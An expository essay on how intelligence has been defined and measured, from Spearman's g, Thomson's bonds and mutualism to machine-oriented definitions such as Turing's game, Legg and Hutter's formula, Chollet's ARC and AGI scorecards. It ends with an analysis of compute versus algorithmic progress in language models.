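The vocabulary test therefore has a loading of 0.8, and g accounts for 64 percent of the variance in its scores. Boring was correlating an ability with intelligence itself. His reading would have been right if he had been correlating two tests that depend equally on g. By the same rule, if two such tests have a correlation of 0.6, each has a loading of √0.6, and g accounts for 60 percent of the variance in each.

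Three tests can't show whether the theory is true, because three loadings can be found to fit almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test provides a check. If it has a loading of 0.5, its correlations with the other three are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs should always give the same result:

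0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168.

Spearman looked for patterns of this kind, but scores on real tests of similar skills usually correlate more strongly than g alone predicts. Psychologists therefore add narrower factors for groups of tests and place g above them.

The model also explains why Boring could say that no test measures pure intelligence and still trust a total score. When a psychologist adds up scores from many different tests, the effects of special abilities tend to cancel out. If ten tests each have a loading of 0.7 on g, their total correlates 0.95 with g.

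Boring suggested thinking of the common factor as "power" in the physicist's sense, meaning work done in a given time. A special ability is then like a machine that uses the power for one purpose. People with less power can still do the work, as a car with a weak engine can climb a hill in low gear, but they take longer. The comparison fits the tests of the time partly because most of them were timed, so the fit is weak evidence that intelligence itself is a kind of speed. The comparison also assumes that the common factor is something real inside people's heads, which the correlations alone don't show.

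### The same correlations without a single cause

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had already explained why. He realized as early as 1914 that the data didn't require Spearman's interpretation, according to Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson used dice throws to imitate test scores and argued that Spearman's evidence was consistent with a general ability existing or not. He later developed this into a theory that the mind has many small, independent elements, called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them.

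Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, equally important and unrelated to one another. A vocabulary test uses 6,400 of them, chosen at random, and an arithmetic test uses 4,900. On average, the two tests will share 64 percent of 4,900, or 3,136 bonds. If a score is the sum of the bonds a test uses, the correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

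3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56.

This matches Spearman's model exactly. With 3,600 bonds for the memory test, the other two correlations are again 0.48 and 0.42. In Spearman's model, test scores correlate because people differ in one general ability, whereas in Thomson's they correlate only because the tests use some of the same bonds, and no general ability exists. *Measuring mental capacity* compares the two models in more detail and concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

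*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports three objections that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although under the theory they should use few bonds. Scores on some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly, while scores for repeating digits forward and backward correlate only modestly. Brain damage can destroy one ability and leave others intact, which is hard to explain if the abilities share so many bonds.

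Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies let the child use that memory more efficiently. They compared this to the ecology of lakes. If some lakes have cleaner water, more plants and more kinds of fish than others, the clean water may help the plants and the plants may help the fish, so biologists don't have to assume a single hidden quality of good lakes.

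Their simulation works like this:

1. Each simulated person has 16 abilities. Each ability has a level it would reach by itself, drawn at random and unrelated to the levels for the person's other abilities.
2. All the abilities start near zero and grow.
3. Each ability gets a small boost from every other ability, in proportion to how developed that other ability is.
4. When growth stops, the researchers calculate the correlations between abilities across 1,000 simulated people.

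With a boost of 0.05, each ability ends at the level it would have reached by itself plus 0.05 times the sum of the other fifteen final levels. Solving the sixteen equations together gives

final level = (own level + 0.2 × the sum of all sixteen own levels) / 1.05.

The sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, so a person with a high sum does better at everything. The calculated correlation is about 0.51, and the simulation gave close to 0.5. Standard statistical analysis then finds a single common factor, although nobody put one into the model. With no boost, the correlations are about zero.

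The sum differs from g because a high sum can come from an excellent memory in one person and a gift for language in another. There need not be a single gene or feature of the brain that explains both, though many researchers had hoped to find one.

Mutualism also helps explain a finding that casts doubt on Boring's claim that intelligence is largely predetermined at five. In 1949, the psychologist Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's test results in their first three years and their results at eighteen. The correlation rises during childhood but is quite high only from about age eleven. In the simulation, early scores depend mainly on how quickly each ability starts to grow, which has no effect on its final level.

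The evidence for mutualism is mixed. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested it with data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. If abilities become linked as they grow, the general factor should strengthen during childhood. It strengthened only slightly up to about age ten, and much or all of that increase seemed to come from giving different age groups different numbers of tests. This counts against mutualism, though not decisively, because in some simulations by van der Maas and colleagues the factor reached full strength very early in development. They also acknowledge that a complete explanation may need parts of all three theories. Kovacs (2016) notes that if a single cause lies behind g, nobody has identified it.

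The common factor in people's scores is well established, but its cause is still unknown. Boring had good reason to call it a common factor, but less reason to compare it to power.

### Whether a test can define what it measures

Four years after Boring's article, the physicist Percy Bridgman made a similar idea famous in *The Logic of Modern Physics*. Operationalism, as the view became known, holds that scientific concepts need operational definitions, which fix a concept by the procedure used to measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman had a practical reason to worry about measurement, because he produced such high pressures in his laboratory that all existing gauges failed. He had to invent new ones and ask what "pressure" meant in a range where nobody had measured it.

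Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. People measure a room with a ruler, but the distance to the moon by timing light. For Bridgman, these were strictly two concepts. He allowed scientists to use the same name for both if the methods gave the same results, within experimental error, wherever both worked.

In *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, Verhaegh calls Boring's view of intelligence "proto-operationist" because it came before Bridgman's book, which Boring later taught in a seminar. The label fits Boring's slogan better than the rest of his article. A strict operationalist would say the tests are all there is to intelligence, but Boring used the tests to look for a common factor that no single test measures.

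A strict operational definition makes a bad test impossible. Suppose an employer writes twenty questions about baseball and calls them an intelligence test. If intelligence is whatever intelligence tests test, this one can't be wrong. Boring could reply that the questions don't count until the scores correlate with those of established tests. But then he needs a way to choose the first tests. Binet and his successors chose puzzles that seemed to call for intelligence, so they relied on the vague everyday idea that the definition was meant to replace. Relying on that idea is acceptable in a first step but not in a complete definition.

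Psychologists now ask about a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. This question makes sense only if the ability is more than a score on that test.

A strict definition also gives each test its own concept. Alpha and Beta, the two army tests, would measure Alpha-intelligence and Beta-intelligence. Bridgman's allowance for methods that agree doesn't help much, because a correlation of 0.80 still allows many men to rank high on one test and much lower on the other. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's approach would produce endless separate concepts of length and temperature, when one aim of science is to connect different observations in a simple system. Boring avoided this problem by treating the tests as imperfect measures of one common factor, but that required going beyond his definition.

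Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom defend the slogan in a different way. They argue that if mutualism is true, an intelligence score is an index, like the Dow Jones average, which summarizes the share prices of selected American companies. Nobody thinks that a hidden "Dow" inside those companies makes their prices rise. An intelligence score would likewise summarize several abilities without measuring anything beyond them, and in that sense intelligence would be whatever the tests measure.

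They accept that different selections of tests produce different indexes. Psychologists can choose between indexes on practical grounds, such as how well each predicts success at school or work. An index could even include the number of books a person owns. Tests can still be bad, because an index can be useless for its purpose. The employer's baseball questions would be a poor way to choose accountants, whatever the employer called them.

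This is a good defense of intelligence scores as summaries, but it holds only if mutualism, or another theory without a single cause, is right. If Spearman was right, there is a real quantity that tests can measure well or badly. The defense also gives up much of what people want from the word "intelligence", because an index can predict who will do well at school but can't explain why, just as a fall in the Dow doesn't explain why shares fell.

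The history of temperature supports Boring's idea of starting with a measurement and extending the definition later. People built thermometers in the early 1600s, more than two centuries before physicists could explain temperature by the motion of molecules. The first thermometer makers knew little more about temperature than that a liquid or gas expands when it feels warmer.

People could still discover that some thermometers were bad. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees Celsius, so a water thermometer falls when it should rise. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree in between. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc mixed known amounts of hot and cold water, calculated how warm the mixture should be, and found that mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated temperature. In 1848, Lord Kelvin proposed a scale that didn't depend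 on any particular liquid or gas. If people had defined temperature as whatever a thermometer showed, they would have had no reason to make these improvements.

Physicists found other laws involving temperature that let them correct their thermometers. More than a century after Spearman, psychologists can predict many things from intelligence scores, but they have no comparable theory of what produces the common factor. Lippmann expected the claim to measure native intelligence to be discredited like phrenology, whose followers measured skulls to learn about character. The tests have done much better than phrenology, since they predict school performance and agree with one another. But the success of thermometers doesn't guarantee that psychologists will find a single quantity behind the scores.

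### When a whole generation scores higher

Intelligence test scores rose over the twentieth century, which made the slogan much harder to defend. Van der Maas and colleagues put the gain at about one standard deviation, or 15 points, per generation. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average. Psychologists set the average at 100 and update the scale from time to time to keep it there, which hides the rise.

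At that rate, people two generations ago would average about 70 by today's standards. Psychologists have traditionally treated scores below about 70 as one sign of intellectual disability, so about half of that generation would fall in this range. Hardly anyone believes that half of them were intellectually disabled. But if intelligence is exactly what the tests test, and the old and new scores measure the same thing, people did become that much more intelligent.

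Boring's provisional version lets researchers ask what changed. If only the common factor had risen by one standard deviation, the three tests in the earlier example would gain 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations, matching their loadings. A larger gain on memory than on vocabulary would suggest that something else had changed too, such as a particular skill or people's familiarity with that kind of question. Van der Maas and colleagues report that the real gains are uneven across tests. A rise in the common factor would also produce uneven gains, so researchers have to check whether the gains match the loadings.

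Proposed causes of the rise in scores include better nutrition, smaller families, more education, a more complex environment and better test-taking strategies. Better nutrition might make people more capable in general, while better test-taking might raise scores without making them much more capable of anything else. Scores alone don't show whether people became more capable in general or mainly better at taking tests.

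Boring's observation that people keep their rank is compatible with a large rise, because everybody can improve together. Lippmann had warned about this kind of confusion with the example of a boy whose weight is 101 percent of the average for his age one year, 102 percent the next and 101 percent the year after. The boy is gaining weight every year, like the other children, but someone who sees only these percentages might conclude that his diet has no effect on his weight.

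A test can therefore rank people well within one generation but compare generations poorly. Machines differ from the people who take these tests far more than those people differ from their grandparents.

### Mazes and machines

Boring himself set a limit on using tests beyond the group they were made for. Psychologists of his day tested animals by having them learn a maze or open a puzzle box. He wrote that such a task involves a special ability as well as the common factor, and that nobody could consider it a test of intelligence, in his sense, until correlations showed a connection. Without such correlations, a rat that learns a maze quickly has shown only that it is good at learning that maze.

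The same applies to machines. People who are good at arithmetic also tend to have large vocabularies, so a person's arithmetic score is some evidence of their other abilities. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but has no vocabulary. Under Boring's rule, a language model's high score on a human intelligence test shows only that it is good at that test.

To go further, researchers would have to give many different machines a variety of tests and see whether the same machines tend to do well on all of them. Researchers have since found common factors in AI benchmark scores, but these need not be the same as the one found in people. Thomson's objection also applies to common factors in machines, because the same machines could do well on many tests without having any single general ability.

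## Definitions of intelligence made for machines

Boring could put off a full definition because everyone who took his tests was human. Since 1950, people who want to judge machines have proposed their own tests and definitions. Some ignore human psychology, and others borrow from it.

### Turing's game

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick it out. Like Boring, Turing replaced a disputed word with a procedure, but Turing's judges can ask about anything, so nobody has to agree on a list of abilities first.

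*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews the main objections to the Turing test, including that a machine could pass without being intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a giant table. If a judge has 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn and the conversation lasts 20 turns, the table needs 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ entries, but the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block is right that passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But nobody could build his machine, so any machine that passed would have to do something cleverer than look up replies.

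A bigger problem is that the game rewards machines for seeming human. A machine that instantly multiplies large numbers reveals that it is a machine, so its makers have to slow it down and add typing errors. One judge mistook a woman for a machine because she seemed to know too much about Shakespeare. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular kind of person, but only 36 percent of the time when it had basic instructions.

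Matt Mahoney proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with a score for how well a program compresses text. The better a program predicts the next character, the fewer bits it needs to store it. Legg and Hutter put the best programs of the time at about 1.5 bits per character of English and people at about 1. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 nats per token equals 1.94 / 0.693 = 2.8 bits, or about 0.7 bits per character if a token averages four characters. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but language models had probably overtaken people on this measure by 2022, though few people would say Chinchilla had human-level intelligence.

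### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate in which the total reward can't exceed 1.
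- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.
- Υ is the agent's intelligence, a single number.

Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10. Their weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one scores 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625. One that earns none in the simple environment and all of it in the complex one scores about 0.001, roughly 1/64 as much.

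Complex environments can still matter as a group. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, which leaves room for as many as 896 ten-bit environments beside the three-bit one. Together they would weigh seven times as much as the simple one, but an agent would have to do well in many of them to benefit. This is why Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, which can only play chess, below a very basic learning program that gains a little in almost every environment. The program keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the best one.

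The formula defines intelligence exactly, for animals and machines as well as people, which disproves the claim that nobody has specified it. But no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing the agent in randomly generated environments. They also defend having a definition that no test fully captures. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed set of tests, somebody could design a sequence that has a simple pattern but still passes them all. A similar argument counts against defining intelligence as whatever a fixed set of tests measures.

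The formula may not measure what people mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter admit that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specializes in processing input from the human senses. A machine might therefore outscore people without being able to do most of their work.

The weights are also open to question. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is best. Intelligence tests reward the same preference for simplicity. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. Even someone who accepts Occam's razor could object that it is advice about what to believe and doesn't show that success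 in simple worlds should count for more than success in complicated ones.

The most damaging problem is that the length of a description depends on the programming language. If another language described the complex environment in 3 bits and the simple one in 10, the ranking of the two agents would reverse. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be extreme even for AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score in the original language:

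1. Find out which action AIXI takes first.
2. Describe an environment in which that action means no reward ever, while any other first action brings the full reward.
3. Choose a language in which this environment has 99.9 percent of the total weight.
4. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

They used a similar method to show that an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score, and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

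Nobody would choose such a language except to make this point. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple languages would barely change the scores of highly intelligent machines. But they didn't prove this, and researchers have not found a convincing rule for which languages count as natural. People could agree on one language by convention, as they agreed on the length of a meter. The scores would then have a definite meaning, but the choice of language would still affect how the machines ranked.

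### Learning from little

François Chollet, then at Google, objected to measuring skill at all in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can give a program almost any skill by supplying enough training data or writing enough rules themselves, so skill may say more about the developers than about the program. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several details, his measure is an average over many tasks of

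difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience).

The top line is larger when a task differs more from anything the system has met before. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn a new card game equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition. A third program might play just as well without practice because its programmer wrote in the winning strategy, but that strategy counts as prior knowledge and leaves the program almost nothing to generalize.

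The exact formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it either. Chollet offered a practical substitute called ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles are meant to require only basic background knowledge, such as counting and recognizing objects.

Comparing how efficiently a person and a machine learn requires deciding what counts as prior knowledge. Evolution gave people a head start, but nobody knows how to measure it in the same units as a language model's training text. Unless that head start is enormous, people learn far more efficiently, since even GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes of reading.

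Legg and Hutter argued against including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against counting the size of the brain or computer, but Chollet's definition counts how much knowledge and practice a system needs. Legg and Hutter's own formula also favors agents that learn from less experience, so the two definitions are more similar than they seem.

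A more practical objection is that an inefficient learner can still become very capable. A machine that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person may get it overnight in a simulation. An employer, or someone worried about losing a job, would care more about what the machine can do than about how much practice it needed.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Todd's early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*). This definition doesn't rely on any theory of the mind, and it has the advantage that people can check it by looking at jobs.

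The word "most" is ambiguous. Suppose a system could do everything that people do at a computer and nothing else. It would count as AGI only if computer work makes up more than half of all work, and that may depend on whether one counts hours, wages or kinds of task. Todd takes the definition to mean that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job, which is a much stricter requirement than "most".

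The work people do also changes. Two centuries ago, most people worked on farms. Machines now do most of that work, and people earn their living in other ways. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people are still paid to do, each job that machines take over no longer counts, and the definition becomes harder to meet. OpenAI could fix this by naming a year and using the jobs of that year.

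An even simpler economic test is profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can be worth billions without being generally intelligent.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. To make the definition measurable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top,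 broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom.

The group chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI. It then scored two of OpenAI's language models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
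| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test long-term memory, an examiner might ask the model to recall an address mentioned earlier in the day or the main conflict in a movie shown last weekend. Another task tests whether the model will describe Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never fought. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and planning, but none for working out a card-sorting rule when told only whether each attempt was right.

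The table shows where GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 and where it didn't. By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not added any 2026 models to the project's website. Todd expected GPT-5.4, with suitable software around it, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100 percent on every ability.

The total depends on the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues admit are only one reasonable choice. GPT-5 earned 29 of 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and 28 of 70 for everything else. If the first three abilities counted for half of the total, its score would be 68 instead of 57.

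The list of abilities may not suit machines either, because skills that go together in people may not go together in a machine. Legg and Hutter similarly objected to giving machines human intelligence tests, which rely on the assumption that the test-taker isn't just a collection of programs for answering common test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing many narrow skills separately and telling examiners to reword questions or use new ones. But they leave examiners to judge whether a model can do each task, so two careful examiners could reach different totals.

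### Why the kind of average matters

If a machine scores 90 percent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, the ordinary mean is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81 percent, which looks close to human level. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

But the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If the tenth score rises from 0 to 1 percent, an improvement nobody would notice in the machine itself, the ordinary mean goes from 81 to 81.1, while the geometric mean goes from 0 to 57.

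*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) rescored both models with a family of averages that runs from the ordinary mean through the geometric mean to the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores most. The overall score is the average across this family. For GPT-5, Fourati started from an earlier total of 58.

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
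| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which should make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing the zero with a millionth of the full score, which gave a mean of 16. Using 1 percent instead would have given about 39. The 16 therefore depends more on the size of the replacement than on GPT-5's performance, and it also affects the overall score of 24.

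Fourati supports the lower scores by comparing them with other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles, and these results are closer to GPT-5's lower score of 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because the designers of a puzzle set decide how hard to make it, and the same model might have scored close to 58 on easier puzzles.

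Fourati is right that strength in one area doesn't always make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. If most jobs require all ten abilities, an average that drops sharply when any score is zero is more informative. But an adult who was born deaf might score zero for auditory processing, and a geometric mean would give that person a general intelligence of zero. Neither kind of average shows which abilities are essential.

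### A profile in place of a score

Google DeepMind's answer is not to reduce the results to one number. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The procedure has three stages:

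1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent group should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those adults the system beats, and show the ten results side by side.

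Comparing machines with a real sample of people is a clear improvement on judging what a well-educated adult could do, and it lets us see how demanding a standard is. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That is true for any single faculty, but most people would not beat the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would. A machine could therefore fall short of this standard and still be more capable overall than most adults.

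The two groups also disagree about what belongs on the list, although both drew on research into human minds. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. They also don't treat mathematics and general knowledge, two of GPT-5's strongest areas, as separate faculties.

A deeper disagreement is over whether to test a model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system because that is what people use. They acknowledge that this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues call some of these aids "capability contortions" and warn that they hide missing abilities. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may compensate by rereading its entire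 record of a project before every step, but this becomes slow and expensive, and it fails when the work lasts for weeks.

Burnell and colleagues illustrated their method only with three imaginary systems, because good tests for several faculties didn't exist. To get such tests, Google DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website. The contest offered $200,000 for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). Entries closed on April 16, 2026, with results due on June 1.

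In November, Google DeepMind launched a benchmark with a different purpose. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) describes 544 prompts that test reliability. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that models have to answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. A model with a 99 percent chance of getting each question right has less than a 0.5 percent chance of answering 544 in a row without a mistake. A second contest offered $50,000 for simple tasks that the best models still get wrong.

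### One model under four definitions

Judgments of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026, differ widely depending on the definition used. Stronger models have followed, so these judgments apply to the AI of early 2026.

| Definition | Does Claude Opus 4.6 meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | Probably | GPT-4.5, an older model, had already fooled most judges |
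| Chollet's efficiency | No clear cutoff, but probably well below people | It learned from far more text than anyone could read |
| OpenAI's charter | No | It couldn't manage most jobs without help |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Almost certainly not | GPT-5 scored 57, and gaps in memory and vision remained |

Legg and Hutter's formula couldn't be used to decide whether a system is AGI, since nobody can calculate the score and the formula sets no minimum score for AGI.

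Todd's examples are the most useful for the charter's definition. He judged the best models of early 2026 able to do coding tasks lasting several hours at an expert level, but worse than almost anyone at projects longer than a couple of days, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also struggled to run a vending machine when customers tried to cheat them. Some replied that the models were already intelligent enough and only lacked the right harness. Todd thought some of the gaps were in the models themselves, and that if only the harness was missing, AGI would not exist until somebody built it.

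Better long-term memory would affect the four verdicts differently. It could raise the total score for the ten abilities by as much as 10 points. It might also allow a model to manage a renovation to completion or learn a job over several months, which would matter a great deal under OpenAI's charter. It would make almost no difference to a five-minute conversation with one of Turing's judges.

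## What has driven AI progress, and whether more of it would be enough

By most definitions of intelligence designed for machines, the language models of 2026 are well ahead of those of 2020. People who think better hardware would make general AI easy attribute this progress to the growth in compute. People who say the same of better algorithms can reply that developers also changed their methods more than once. What to expect next depends on which mattered more, because a company can't order new ideas for next year the way it can order chips.

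### Dividing the credit

Compute is easier to measure than algorithmic progress, since researchers can estimate it from the number of chips a developer used and how long they ran. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the largest language models grows about fivefold a year. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, algorithms have improved threefold.

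Anson Ho and colleagues estimated this in 2024 from more than 200 test results of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They worked in three steps:

1. Start with a scaling law.
2. Add the year to the formula, so that a later model can have a lower error with the same size and data.
3. Find the rate of yearly improvement that best fits the test results.

The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The uncertainty range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.8.

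Error in predicting text doesn't measure much of what newer models can do. In December 2025, Ho and a different group of colleagues used scores on many benchmarks instead. Few models have scores on all the same benchmarks, so the group rated each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, and adjusted the ratings until they reproduced the known scores. Examiners use similar methods to compare students who sat different exams. The group estimated progress of about sixfold a year, but with a range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

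An estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also from December 2025, was 16-fold to 60-fold. It measures how fast cheaper models catch up with a level that an expensive model reached first. Catching up can be easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on a big model's answers.

These numbers imply very different histories. Compute and algorithms multiply each other, so the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms. With fivefold growth in compute and threefold progress in algorithms, compute's share is

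ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 ≈ 59 percent.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute's share of the combined growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 47% |
| MIRI, low end | 16× | 37% |
| MIRI, high end | 60× | 28% |

So compute might account for most of the progress or little more than a quarter of it. Better data would narrow that range, but it may be impossible to separate the effects of compute from those of algorithms.

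Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The group removed the main improvements from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together, these improvements explained a gain of less than tenfold, and others that the group knew only from other papers added less than another tenfold. That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

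Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, with transformers, which process all the words of a passage together. Researchers began making this change around 2017. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models and grows with model size. When Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this growth, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

An example shows why this leaves no single correct way to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. Suppose a new design halves the compute needed for a small training run, and the saving doubles each time the run gets ten times larger. On a run a million times larger, the saving is 2 × 2⁶ = 128-fold. The bigger computers and the new design are together equivalent to 128 million times the original compute. If the design came first, it accounts for a factor of 2 and the computers for 64 million.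 If the computers came first, they account for a million and the design for 128. The total is the same in either order.

The finding is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's expectation that a new method will produce human-level AI on one gaming graphics card, because algorithms seem to have improved much more slowly on small machines than the headline figures suggest. The transformer does fit the algorithm claim, since it is a short recipe that made an enormous difference, but nobody could see how good it was until it ran on large computers.

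### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the better model. Informed outsiders had expected GPT-5 to use more compute. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* forecast that it would be about as large as GPT-4.5 and would take about $2 billion of compute, or 10²⁷ FLOP.

The difference lies in how OpenAI trained the model after pretraining, the stage in which it learned to predict text. In the later stage, called post-training, developers shape the model's behavior, for instance by rewarding it when it writes out a long chain of reasoning and reaches the correct answer to a math problem. OpenAI had become much better at post-training, and the gains outweighed the loss from using less compute.

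GPT-5 was a success for algorithms, but Epoch AI doubts that OpenAI was choosing better methods over more compute. It thinks the new techniques were probably not mature enough to use at GPT-4.5's scale, and that competitors were pressing OpenAI to release something soon. It expected the next flagship model to use more compute again. A model that reasons at length also does far more computation for each answer, so some of the computation had moved from training to use.

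### What OpenAI's loss figures add

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for pretraining alone, which make it possible to check this story. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss, also called "log-perplexity", of several models. Pachocki measured it on OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these numbers are not comparable with the loss of 1.94 predicted for Chinchilla.

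| | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
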